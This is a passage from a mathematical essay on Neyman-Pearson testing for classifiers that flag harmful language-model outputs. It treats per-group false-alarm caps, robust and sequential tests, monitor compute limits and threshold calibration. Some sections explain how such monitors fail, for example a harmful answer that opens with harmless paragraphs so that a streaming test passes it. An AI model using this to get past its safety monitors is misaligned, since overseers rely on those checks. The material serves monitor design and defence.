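In the example, a test that tosses a coin for both c and d can satisfy the first condition only if both forms are ties. That gives two equations:

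- form c: 0.005λ₁ + 0.04λ₂ = 0.40;
- form d: 0.02λ₁ + 0.01λ₂ = 0.20.

The solution is λ₁ = 16/3 for general users and λ₂ = 28/3 for security staff. At these weights the benign side of the comparison is about 11.7 for form a and 2.36 for form b, above their harmful probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30. No bracket is positive, so the bound is 0.02 × (16/3 + 28/3) = 0.293. The test with the two coins reaches this bound, so it is optimal.

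### The least favourable mixture

Dividing the weights by their total, 44/3, gives shares of 4/11 and 7/11. The rule is then an ordinary likelihood-ratio test of Q(x) against a single benign distribution, made up of 4/11 general users and 7/11 security staff, with a threshold of 44/3, or about 14.7. This distribution is called the least favourable mixture.

The name comes from a comparison with other blends. Any test that respects both caps also keeps the average false-alarm rate within 2%, whatever shares the average uses. The best test for a blend therefore detects at least as much as the best test for the composite problem. Here is what happens if the operator caps only the average:

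| General users' share | Best rule for the blend | Detection | False alarms, general users | False alarms, security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | all of b and c, 50% of d | 80.0% | 2.0% | 29.5% |
| 95% | all of c, 77% of b | 63.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| 50% | 89% of c | 35.6% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 36.4% (4/11) | 27% of c, 93% of d | 29.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0% | all of d, 25% of c | 30.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

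Detection is lowest at 4/11, where the best rule for the blend can also satisfy both separate caps.

The shares in the least favourable mixture don't depend on how much each group uses the system. Security staff have a share of 7/11 even if they send only 5% of the traffic. An operator who sets a threshold on pooled traffic gets the 95% row of the table, where detection looks more than twice as good but nearly a quarter of security staff's harmless outputs are flagged. The 0.1% target that Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat conversations was also a cap on the false-alarm rate averaged over pooled traffic. *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (2025) analyses caps on average false-alarm rates in general and again finds a likelihood-ratio threshold, but against a mixture whose shares the operator fixes in advance.

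### A different coin for each form

Both c and d lie exactly at the threshold. With a single benign group, the lemma allows a rule that flags all tied outputs with the same probability, which would be 22/45 for the least favourable mixture. That rule would have the same 29.3% detection rate and an average false-alarm rate of 2%, but it would flag 1.2% of general users' outputs and 2.4% of security staff's, breaking the cap for security staff.

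Lowering the common coin's probability to 2/5 brings the false-alarm rate for security staff back to 2% but reduces detection to 24%. Without a coin, the operator can flag only d, which detects 20%. Reaching 29.3% requires a coin probability that depends on the form, so in Rudloff and Karatzas's general solution the probability is a function of x.

The operator also loses the freedom to divide the tie set in any way that uses up the cap, because with two binding caps and two tied forms, the pair 4/15 and 14/15 is the only solution. The coin is now harder to explain to users, since the system treats c and d differently although both have the same ratio to the mixture. It does so because most of the false alarms on d fall on general users and most of those on c fall on security staff, so each form mainly uses up a different group's cap.

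### When suitable weights exist

Weak duality always holds and is easy to prove. Strong duality means that some choice of weights and harmful distribution makes the bound equal to the best achievable detection rate. With finitely many groups and forms, this follows from linear programming theory. Strong duality is harder to establish for infinite families, such as one with a separate benign distribution for every possible average prompt length, and statisticians took several decades to work out when suitable weights exist.

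Abraham Wald proved that a least favourable distribution exists when the set of parameters is compact. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, then reached the same conclusion for hypothesis testing under a much weaker restriction. According to Rudloff and Karatzas, Lehmann worked with finitely many alternatives and reduced the composite problem to a test between two single distributions. Chernoff and Scheffe (1952), in *A Generalization of the Neyman-Pearson Fundamental Lemma*, studied maximisation under several side conditions. Their conditions were equations, whereas a cap is an inequality, which a rule can satisfy while staying below the limit.

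Krafft and Witting (1967), in *Optimale Tests und ungünstigste Verteilungen*, were apparently the first to apply convex duality to hypothesis testing. They used Lagrange duality, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint, and showed that if suitable multipliers exist, a test of the threshold form is optimal and every optimal test has that form. They left open whether the multipliers exist for infinite families. Baumann (1968), in *Eine parameterfreie Theorie der ungünstigsten Verteilungen für das Testen von Hypothesen*, proved that a least favourable solution always exists if one also accepts "contents", which behave like probabilities but need to add up correctly only over finitely many pieces.

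Suitable weights on the groups may not exist. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, harmful outputs have mean 1, and there is a benign group for every mean below 0. The best test under a 2% cap flags scores above about 2.05, the threshold that would give a benign group with mean 0 a false-alarm rate of exactly 2%. No group has mean 0, so every group's rate is below 2%, and no weights can meet the condition that each group with positive weight has a rate equal to the cap.

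Cvitanic and Karatzas (2001), in *Generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma via convex duality*, dealt with this by enlarging the benign family. They added every non-negative function W for which

Σ W(x) φ(x) ≤ α for every allowed test φ.

By definition, the added distributions don't rule out any test that was allowed before, so adding them doesn't change the problem. In the example with normal scores, they include the missing distribution with mean 0.

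The set had to be enlarged because the existence proof obtains the minimizer as a limit of candidates whose bounds approach the minimum. By a theorem of János Komlós, some subsequence of these candidates has running averages that converge almost everywhere, but the limit need not be a mixture of the original distributions. The enlarged set is convex and contains all such limits, so the minimum is always attained inside it. The drawback is that the optimal rule now compares Q with some W that may not correspond to any mixture of real user groups.

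Later work on e-values enlarges the family of benign distributions in a similar way. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under every benign distribution. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls the enlarged family the effective null hypothesis and uses the normal distributions with negative means as an example. In *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024), the optimal e-value for a composite problem still depends on a likelihood ratio, but a member of the enlarged family replaces the single benign distribution.

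### The theorem of 2010

Rudloff and Karatzas avoided the enlargement by assuming more about the families. All the distributions must have densities with respect to one common reference distribution. The harmful family must be convex, so any blend of its members is also a member. Both families must be weakly compact, which means roughly that every sequence of members has a subsequence whose probabilities for each event converge to those of a member. The benign groups with means below 0 fail this condition, because a sequence of means rising towards 0 has a limit outside the family.

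Under these assumptions, for any cap α strictly between 0 and 1, there exist a best test φ*, a harmful distribution Q* in the family and non-negative weights λ such that:

- φ*(x) = 1 if Q*(x) > Σ_i λ_i P_i(x), and φ*(x) = 0 if Q*(x) < Σ_i λ_i P_i(x), with coin probabilities that may vary where the two sides are equal;
- the false-alarm rate of φ* is exactly α for every group that carries weight;
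- φ* detects at least as much under every other harmful distribution in the family as it does under Q*.

The lowest bound equals the best test's lowest detection rate. For infinitely many groups, an integral again replaces the sum, and the best test's false-alarm rate equals the cap in all groups except possibly a set with zero total weight.

The proof has two stages. The first uses a minimax theorem to show that the operator can achieve the same detection rate against the worst harmful distribution Q whether they choose the test before or after learning Q. This stage requires the family of harmful distributions to be convex and weakly compact. The second stage fixes Q and applies Fenchel duality to the problem of minimising f(φ) + g(Aφ). Here f(φ) is the negative of the test's detection rate, and Aφ is the list of its false-alarm rates, one for each group. The function g is zero if every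 rate is within the cap and infinite otherwise.

A general theorem then gives strong duality and the existence of the weights, as long as some test stays within the caps even after small changes to all of its false-alarm rates. The test that never flags anything qualifies, since its rates are all zero and α is positive. Krafft and Witting's results require a separate proof that a dual solution exists, whereas the argument here proves existence together with strong duality. Because the benign family is compact, the weights form an ordinary measure on the actual groups. *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations* (2019) studies a related problem without assuming compactness.

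The assumptions do not rule out any finite list of groups and harms. A finite family is always weakly compact. A finite list of harms is not convex, but the operator can add every mixture of them without changing the problem, because a test's detection rate on a mixture is a weighted average of its rates on the individual harms and so cannot be below the lowest of those rates.

### Two kinds of harm

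The example can also include a second kind of harm, which takes forms a to d with probabilities 0.20, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10. The earlier rule detects 29.3% of the first kind but only 25.3% of the second.

The new max-min rule flags c with probability 1/3 and d with probability 2/3, and detects 26.7% of each kind of harm. Security staff are still at their 2% cap. General users have a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so their cap no longer binds and their weight is zero. The hardest harmful distribution, Q*, is one third the first kind of harm and two thirds the second. Outputs c and d are each 40/3 times as likely under Q* as they are for security staff, so the bound on detection is 0.02 × 40/3, or 26.7%.

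A rule that has the threshold form and uses the whole cap is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. A rule that flags half of c and nothing else also has the threshold form, uses all of security staff's cap and detects 26.7% of the blend, but it detects only 20% of the first kind of harm and 30% of the second. The theorem needs its third condition because the coins have to balance the kinds of harm as well as the groups.

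Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *The Minimax Principle*, give a short way to check whether a candidate test is max-min optimal. The best test of one benign blend against one harmful blend is max-min optimal if it stays within every group's cap and its detection rate on the harmful blend equals its lowest rate on any single kind of harm. Any other test that stays within every group's cap also stays within the cap for the benign blend, so it cannot detect more of the harmful blend. Its lowest rate on a single kind of harm is at most its rate on the blend, so that lowest rate cannot exceed the candidate's.

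They write that the main difficulty is guessing the two blends, though symmetry sometimes helps. In one of their examples, n independent measurements all have mean 0 in the benign case, and exactly one has a known higher mean ξ in the harmful case. These could be the scores of n detectors, each specialised in one kind of harm. By symmetry, the least favourable blend gives every kind of harm an equal share, and the resulting rule flags an output when the sum of exp(ξX_i) over the scores X_i is large. With ξ = 3, one score of 3 counts far more than two scores of 1.5, even though adding up the scores would treat them the same. Real detectors would differ in quality and their scores would be correlated, so this symmetry would rarely hold exactly.

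When the problem has no symmetry, a computer can search for the weights. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) solves a convex optimisation problem to find the least favourable mixture for finitely many benign distributions and one harmful distribution, as in the original four-form example.

An operator might also doubt that the worst case is the right target. If the first kind of harm made up 90% of harmful outputs, the max-min rule would detect 26.7% of all harm, while the earlier rule would detect 28.9%. The operator would give up about two percentage points of overall detection to gain 1.3 points on the rarer kind. That makes sense if the rarer kind is much more dangerous, if nobody knows the proportions, or if attackers can choose which kind to attempt. Otherwise it seems better to average the kinds of harm, weighted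 by frequency and severity, and solve the simpler problem with one harmful distribution.

### What each group's cap costs

In the example with one kind of harm, each cap's weight is the rate at which detection rises as that cap is raised. Raising the cap for general users by 0.1 percentage points would add 0.53 points of detection, while the same increase for security staff would add 0.93. The rate for general users holds only until their cap reaches 2.125%. At that point detection is 30%, and only the cap for security staff binds.

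Rudloff and Karatzas allow a different cap for each group. The bound then multiplies each group's weight by that group's own cap. Baumann had already remarked that it can be sensible to accept more false alarms under part of the null hypothesis in exchange for more power. In the example, doubling the cap for security staff to 4% while keeping general users at 2% would raise detection from 29.3% to 48%. The rule that achieves this flags c and d with probability 4/5 each. The additional false alarms would all fall on security staff.

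Splitting users into more groups protects more of them but can never raise the best detection rate, because each new group adds a constraint. If one group's harmless traffic has the same distribution as harmful traffic, a 2% cap on false alarms for that group limits detection to 2% across all users, however small the group is. Professional red-teamers, who write attacks to test defences, might come close to this case. An operator who promises a cap to every conceivable group may therefore end up with a classifier that detects almost nothing.

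If the classifier has a reliable label for each user's group, it can apply a separate rule to each group, which avoids much of this conflict. If harmful outputs have the same distribution Q in both groups, the system would detect 80% of those from accounts labelled as general users and 30% of those from accounts labelled as security staff. Even if every attacker obtained a security label, detection would be 30%, slightly above the 29.3% possible without labels.

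*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that see such a label, in settings such as bank lending. The classifiers must keep the share of defaulting borrowers whom the bank approves under a cap, and must turn down creditworthy applicants at nearly equal rates across groups. Turning down a creditworthy applicant corresponds to a false alarm here, so the second condition limits the difference in false-alarm rates between groups, whereas separate caps limit the rate in each group. In the example with two kinds of harm, general users have a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and security staff 2%, which separate caps permit but a requirement of exactly equal rates would not. Equalising the rates would mean flagging more of the general users' harmless outputs or fewer of the security staff's, and neither change could raise the lowest detection rate.

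## Mathematical conditions under which the threshold structure breaks

The detection rate and every false-alarm rate are linear in the test φ. Each is a sum over outputs of φ(x) times a number that doesn't depend on φ, which is why the argument for the threshold could treat each output separately. An operator can change the goal substantially without losing this linearity.

### Changes that keep a threshold

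Suppose the average damage s(x) done by a harmful output x varies with x. An operator who wants to prevent as much damage as possible should maximise Σ s(x)Q(x)φ(x). This is the original problem with sQ in place of Q, so the best rule flags when s(x)Q(x)/P(x) exceeds a threshold. The function sQ need not sum to 1, but Rudloff and Karatzas note that their proofs never use that property. Their theorem holds for general integrable functions under the same compactness conditions, as long as the total size of the functions on the benign side is bounded.

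Weighting harmful outputs by severity can reverse the order in which grades are flagged. If harmful outputs that the four-grade judge assigns grade 3 are five times as damaging as the others, grade 3's weighted likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 100, above grade 4's 80. The rule that prevents the most damage under a 1% cap on false alarms then flags two thirds of grade 3 outputs and nothing else. It detects 20% of harmful outputs, compared with 50% for the unweighted rule, but prevents 100 units of damage per 100 harmful outputs, compared with 90.

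An operator could also require that at least a share r of all flags be correct. Precision is a fraction, so this looks nonlinear, but multiplying out gives

(1 − r)πd ≥ r(1 − π)a,

which is linear in φ again. The best rule is a threshold on the ordinary likelihood ratio, at a level that now depends on the prevalence π. If 1% of the four-grade judge's traffic is harmful and 30% of flags must be correct, the best rule flags all of grade 4 and about 56% of grade 3, which detects 57% of harmful outputs. A requirement of 50% would be impossible to meet, because even grade 4 alone gives only 45% correct flags.

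If a performance measure depends on the test only through a and d, and improves when d rises or a falls, then some point on the upper edge of the ROC region is best. Threshold rules can reach every point on that edge if they flip a coin for outputs exactly at the threshold. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) finds a threshold rule for a broad class of such measures, with a threshold that depends on the measure. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) extends the result to cases with ties, where one threshold and one coin probability are enough.

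### Families with no hardest member

The theorem for several groups and harms assumes weakly compact families of distributions. If the harmful family is not weakly compact, the threshold form can fail even with a single benign distribution.

In a constructed example, outputs are either plain text or text in one of infinitely many codes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Benign outputs are plain 99% of the time and use code n with probability 1%/2ⁿ. Harmful outputs of kind n use code n with probability (n + 1)/(2n) and are otherwise plain. Kind 1 always uses its code, kind 2 does so three quarters of the time, and the probability falls towards one half without ever reaching it. The operator wants the highest detection rate that holds for every kind of harm, with false alarms capped at 1%.

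The best test flags plain text with probability u, about 0.39%, and code n with probability (n + u)/(n + 1), which is about 50% for code 1, 67% for code 2 and 75% for code 3. It detects 50.2% of every kind of harm. For kinds far down the list, about half of the harm looks plain, so the operator cannot detect much more than half of it. The operator can match that rate for the early kinds without always flagging their codes, and uses the false alarms this saves to flag some plain text.

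This test flags every output with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A likelihood-ratio test does that only if every output is a tie, meaning its likelihood ratio equals the threshold. If every output were a tie against some member of the harmful family, that member would be identical to the benign distribution. No member is, because benign outputs use codes 1% of the time and every harmful distribution uses them at least half the time.

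Rudloff and Karatzas note that without weak compactness of the harmful family, the minimax equality still holds, but the family may contain no hardest member, only a sequence of ever harder ones. The limit of that sequence may exist only as a finitely additive measure, like Baumann's contents. In the example, the limit puts about half of its probability on the codes collectively but none of that half on any particular code. The ratio of limit probability to benign probability is then about 0.5 for every single output, so it cannot rank them. Rudloff and Karatzas add that outputs may not divide cleanly into those where such a measure outweighs the benign side and those where it does not, a division the 0-1 form requires.

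If the benign family isn't weakly compact, the weights on the groups may also be only finitely additive, and then the change in the order of integration used to derive the bound is no longer valid. *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations* assumes only a weaker condition, that the families are closed under almost-everywhere convergence. The codes don't meet this condition either, because as n grows, the probability of each fixed output converges, but the limits add up to only one half.

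Operators probably don't need to worry much about this failure. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, and every closed family of distributions on a finite set is compact. The loss in the example is also tiny, since flagging every code and no plain text already guarantees 50%. The failure occurs mainly in idealised models, such as scores with normal distributions and an unlimited range of means. However, a finite set of outputs may restore the threshold form without making it useful. If the list stopped at code 1,000, the best rule would again be a threshold rule, but only code 1,000 would lie above the threshold and every other output would be tied.

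### Objectives that are not averages

A false-alarm rate is an average over benign outputs, so it can hide how the burden of false alarms is shared. Someone could reasonably object to this and prefer to limit the burden on whoever is treated worst.

Schied (2004), in *On the Neyman–Pearson Problem for Law-Invariant Risk Measures and Robust Utility Functionals*, solved a financial problem with the same mathematics as the Neyman-Pearson problem. An agent must raise a given amount of capital by selling a claim that pays between zero and a fixed limit, and wants to minimize the risk. For a classifier, the payout corresponds to the flag probability φ(x), the capital to a required detection rate, and the risk to the burden of false alarms. The Neyman-Pearson lemma solves the problem when risk means the average payout. Schied replaced that average with measures such as the average value at risk,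 which averages only the worst share λ of cases.

The solution then changes at a critical point. Up to a critical detection rate v*, the classical test is still optimal. To reach a higher rate v, the operator should take the classical test for v* and flag everything it would pass with a constant probability

β = (v − v*)/(1 − v*).

In Schied's setting this constant is a risk-free loan, which the agent takes out alongside a risky bet.

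For the four-grade judge, with λ = 10% and a required detection rate of 80%, the critical rate is 70%. Flagging grades 3 and 4 achieves this rate, so β is one third.

| Rule | Average flag probability, worst-treated tenth of benign outputs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical: grades 3 and 4, half of grade 2 | 60% | 6% |
| Blended: grades 3 and 4, a third of everything else | 47% | 35% |

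The blended rule does better on the chosen measure, but few operators would want it because it flags a third of the most innocent-looking outputs. The measure counts only the worst-treated tenth, so false alarms outside that tenth do not affect it until they become as likely as those inside. Other fairness measures that look only at the worst-off can also favor rules that spread the harm more widely.

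Ranking outputs by likelihood ratio remains optimal, at least for measures that depend only on how flag probabilities are distributed and not on which outputs receive them. Schied proves that for these measures the best flag probability φ(x) can always be an increasing function of the ratio. But flagging may no longer be all-or-nothing. Some measures lead to two steps, with a flag probability between 0 and 1 in a middle band of ratios. If the penalty for a flag rises faster than in proportion to φ(x), the best φ(x) can increase gradually with the ratio. That would suit a graded response, such as a delay, better than random flagging.

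Later work recovers the threshold in another sense. *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations* allows both error rates to be convex functionals, a class that includes the average value at risk. It proves that under its closure condition, every optimal test is a classical test between some representative pair of distributions. Rudloff (2016), in *Convex Hedging in Incomplete Markets*, finds the same 0-1 structure for an investor who wants to limit the risk of falling short of a promised payment. For the blended rule, Q stays as it is, and P* replaces P:

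| Grade | P | P* | Q | Q/P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.267 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.533 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 8 |

Grades 1 and 2 now tie at the threshold, and the rule flags a third of the outputs in them. So the theorem holds, but P* does not describe any real traffic, and 98% of benign outputs are in the two tied grades. An operator who estimated P and Q perfectly would not find this rule by looking for a threshold on Q/P.

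### Contaminated traffic and the clipped ratio

Estimates of P and Q are never perfect, and a small share of traffic may resemble neither distribution. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) traces the study of this problem to a 1965 paper by Peter Huber. In Huber's model, the true benign distribution is (1 − ε)P + εH, where ε is a known small share and H can be any distribution. The harmful distribution is contaminated in the same way, with its own arbitrary H.

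Huber proved that the best test uses a clipped likelihood ratio. Ratios above an upper limit C count as C, and ratios below a lower limit c count as c. Two equations fix the limits:

- upper limit: Q(L > C)/C − P(L > C) = ε/(1 − ε);
- lower limit: c·P(L < c) − Q(L < c) = ε/(1 − ε).

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give these formulas along with the least favourable pair, the two distributions whose ordinary likelihood ratio is the clipped one. For the four-grade judge with 1% contamination, they work out as follows:

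| Grade | Least favourable P | Least favourable Q | Original ratio | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8910 | 0.109 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.0792 | 0.198 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.01485 | 0.297 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.01495 | 0.396 | 80 | 26.5 |

The worst contamination puts all the strange benign outputs in grade 4 and all the strange harmful ones in grade 1. Under a 1% cap, the robust rule flags only grade 4 outputs, each with probability 67%, and detects at least 26.5% of harmful outputs. The original rule detects 50% of harmful outputs on clean traffic, but its false-alarm rate under the worst contamination is 1.99%, nearly twice the cap.

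Contamination reduces detection most when the cap is strict. If the contaminating distribution H puts all its weight on the output the test is most likely to flag, contamination alone adds ε times that output's flag probability to the false-alarm rate. So when the contamination fraction ε exceeds the cap α, the operator can't flag any output with probability 1 and still guarantee the cap. Under a 0.1% cap, 1% contamination reduces the four-grade judge's guaranteed detection from 8% to 2.6%.

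When outputs are judged one at a time, clipping never reverses the order of two ratios and only creates ties at the upper and lower limits. Clipping matters more when an operator combines several outputs, say from one account, by multiplying their ratios. Without an upper limit, one unusual output with a very large ratio could outweigh all the account's other outputs.

### When one robust ratio serves every cap

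Huber's pair has a property that the least favourable mixtures for user groups lack: it doesn't depend on the cap. The condition behind this is stochastic dominance. Let P* and Q* be the pair and L* their ratio. For every threshold z, and for every P′ and Q′ in the two families,

P*(L* > z) ≥ P′(L* > z) and Q*(L* ≤ z) ≥ Q′(L* ≤ z).

The same pair must produce the most false alarms and the most misses at every threshold. Fauß and colleagues explain that a single ratio then works for all thresholds and any number of independent observations.

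In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen showed which families have such a pair. For each set A of outputs, let v(A) be the highest probability that any member of the family gives to A. The function v is a two-alternating capacity if, besides some continuity conditions,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all sets A and B. If each family consists of all the distributions that stay below a capacity of this kind, a least favourable pair exists. Contamination qualifies, since v(A) is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every non-empty set.

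The earlier example with general users and security staff does not meet this condition. Let A contain forms c and d, and let B contain forms b and d. The highest probabilities are 0.05 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.30 for their union and 0.02 for their intersection. The union and intersection sum to 0.32, which is more than the 0.31 for A and B. No single likelihood ratio works for every cap in this example, because the hardest benign distribution changes with the cap. It is a mixture of 4/11 general users and 7/11 security staff at a 2% cap, but security staff alone at a 3% cap.

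When the Huber-Strassen condition fails, a threshold rule still exists at each separate cap. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) likewise notes that dominance is sufficient but not necessary for a single observation at a fixed threshold. However, the operator must work out the ratio again when changing the cap or combining observations. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017), the two-alternating capacities are the largest known classes with a single robust ratio test, and some other uncertainty models lead to different tests that need randomisation.

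Choosing ε is the harder practical problem. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) objects that the clipping limits depend on ε, which nobody can estimate when the contaminant is unspecified. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions on three outcomes for which a test that assumes slightly too little contamination fails completely as observations accumulate, with its two error rates adding up to nearly 1. Assuming too much can greatly increase the number of observations needed. These specially built cases don't show that typical traffic behaves so badly, but they rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct ε is good enough.

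### Repeated checks on a growing output

A classifier that reads an output while the model is writing makes many decisions about the same text. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and the checks are independent, 1,000 of them give a false-alarm rate of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

for the whole output. To keep the total at 0.1%, each check would need a rate of about 0.0001%. Real checks overlap, since each one rereads most of the same text, so the true total is usually lower. It can't exceed 10%, the sum of the separate rates. A later section covers length-related false alarms in a real classifier.

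The user reads the text as it is generated, so the operator cannot wait to apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the finished text. At each step, the operator can flag the text, pass it, or keep reading, and a single threshold cannot separate these three actions.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, uses two boundaries. Let Lₙ be the probability of the first n pieces of text under Q divided by their probability under P. The test flags when Lₙ reaches an upper boundary A, passes the text when Lₙ falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise reads another piece. To aim for a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald set

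A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Every text the test flags is at least A times as probable under Q as under P. Summing over these texts gives d ≥ A·a, so the false-alarm rate a is at most d/A. The same argument at the lower boundary bounds the miss rate. When the pieces are independent and identically distributed, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer pieces on average, under either P or Q.

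Suppose the four-grade judge grades successive paragraphs independently, with α = 0.1% and β = 10%. The boundaries are then 900 and about 0.1. A grade 4 paragraph followed by a grade 3 paragraph gives a ratio of 1,600, so the test flags the text. Two grade 1 paragraphs give a ratio of 0.012, so the test stops and passes the text.

That last step is dangerous for a safety monitor. Wald's test assumes that the whole text comes from P or the whole text comes from Q, but a harmful answer can open with two harmless paragraphs. The operator could drop the lower boundary and read to the end. By the argument above, flagging when the ratio first reaches 1/α still keeps the false-alarm rate within α, however many checks there are. But a harmless opening lowers the ratio, so more harmful text is needed to trigger a flag. After ten grade 1 paragraphs, it would take seven grade 4 paragraphs in a row to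 reach 1,000.

Resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1 removes the credit from earlier harmless-looking paragraphs, so two grade 4 paragraphs are enough to trigger a flag at any point. But each reset gives another chance of a false alarm, so α no longer bounds the false-alarm probability for the whole text. Clipping can also be used in sequential tests. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes robust tests that remain valid over time even when the contamination changes in response to earlier observations.

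### Ratios that a monitor cannot compute

The lemma does not limit the computation needed to evaluate Q(x)/P(x). The ratio may be well defined but require far more computing power than a monitor has, particularly if the monitor is much smaller than the model it watches. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts and outputs can face severe computational barriers.

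A limit on computing power restricts the monitor to feasible tests, meaning those it can run within the limit. Suppose that for every feasible test, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most η. Then the monitor's detection rate under the cap is at most α + η, even if the total variation distance between P and Q is close to 1. The operator can still randomize between two feasible tests, and the dual bound still holds for them. But the monitor may not be able to reach that bound, because the proof relies on choosing the best action for each output separately, and a feasible test may have to treat alike many outputs that a slower test could tell apart.

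## Statistical guarantees when the likelihoods must be learned

When P and Q are unknown, a trained classifier's score must replace the likelihood ratio. An ideal score ranks outputs in the same order as the ratio.

### From the likelihood ratio to a score

Developers usually train a classifier to estimate the probability that an example is harmful. If a share π of the examples is harmful, Bayes' rule gives this probability as

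s(x) = πQ(x) / (πQ(x) + (1 − π)P(x)) = πL(x) / (πL(x) + 1 − π).

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, use the second form, which shows that the score rises whenever L(x) does. Flagging when s(x) exceeds c is the same as flagging when L(x) exceeds

t = c(1 − π) / (π(1 − c)).

The share π therefore affects the threshold but not the ranking. For the four-grade judge, an ideal classifier would give these scores:

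| Grade | Likelihood ratio | Score if half the training examples are harmful | Score if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

A threshold of 0.9 on the first scale flags the same grades, 3 and 4, as a threshold of 0.1 on the second. A developer can therefore train on a sample that is half harmful, although real traffic is almost all harmless, and set the threshold afterwards. Keeping the customary threshold of 0.5 would be a mistake, because on the first scale it flags every grade with a ratio above 1, and so flags 10% of benign outputs.

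This holds only for changes in the shares of the two classes. If malware requests make up half of the harmful training examples but a tenth of real harmful traffic, the developer has changed Q, and the ranking may change too.

### A wrong ranking and a wrong threshold

A real classifier only approximates the ideal score. If it mistakenly ranks grade 3 above grade 4, detection under a 1% cap falls from 50% to 20%, but the false-alarm rate is still 1%. If the ranking is right but the threshold is low enough to flag all of grades 3 and 4, the false-alarm rate rises to 2%.

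Ranking outputs wrongly lowers the detection rate, while a wrong threshold can break the cap on false alarms. Improving the ranking requires good examples of both harmful and benign outputs, and harmful ones are scarce. Benign examples alone are enough to set the threshold well, even for a poor classifier.

The obvious way to set the threshold is to score some benign examples and take the lowest threshold that flags at most a share α of them. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 examples each. Scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for the benign class and 2 for the harmful class. With a 5% cap, only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate within 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five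 subsets of the data, did no better. A sample rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it, so a threshold whose sample rate is right at the cap has a true rate above the cap about half the time.

The failure can be worse with neural networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* that networks for classifying molecules could exceed the intended error level in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high.

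### The umbrella algorithm

Neyman-Pearson classification is the study of how to learn a classifier with a high detection rate under a cap on false alarms. Its best-known method, the umbrella algorithm of Tong, Feng and Li, works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on the first half together with the harmful examples.
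3. Score the n benign examples in the second half, which form the calibration sample, and sort the scores from lowest to highest: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.
4. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
5. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and flag an output when its score exceeds Tₖ.

The violation probability δ is the chance of breaking the cap that the operator will accept. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of all benign outputs exceed. The actual chance that Tₖ breaks the cap is at most v(k), because Tₖ breaks it only by lying below the ideal threshold, and then at least k of the n calibration scores lie below that threshold. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the chance that k or more do is the binomial sum v(k). If scores can tie, the true chance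 may be smaller than v(k), and the guarantee still holds.

The strictest available choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score in the sample. It breaks the cap with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the algorithm needs at least

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

examples, rounded up. At δ = 5% that is 59 examples for a 5% cap, 2,995 for a 0.1% cap and 5,990 for a 0.05% cap.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 calibration examples and wants a 0.1% cap. On average, 10 of the examples would exceed the ideal threshold. The chance that 4 or fewer would is 2.9%, and the chance that 5 or fewer would is 6.7%. Only 4 examples may therefore exceed the chosen threshold, which is the score at rank 9,996. The observed false-alarm rate is 0.04%, and the gap between that and 0.1% is the price of the guarantee. A larger sample reduces the price:

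| Calibration examples | Examples allowed above the threshold | Observed rate | True rate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.040% | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 0.095% |

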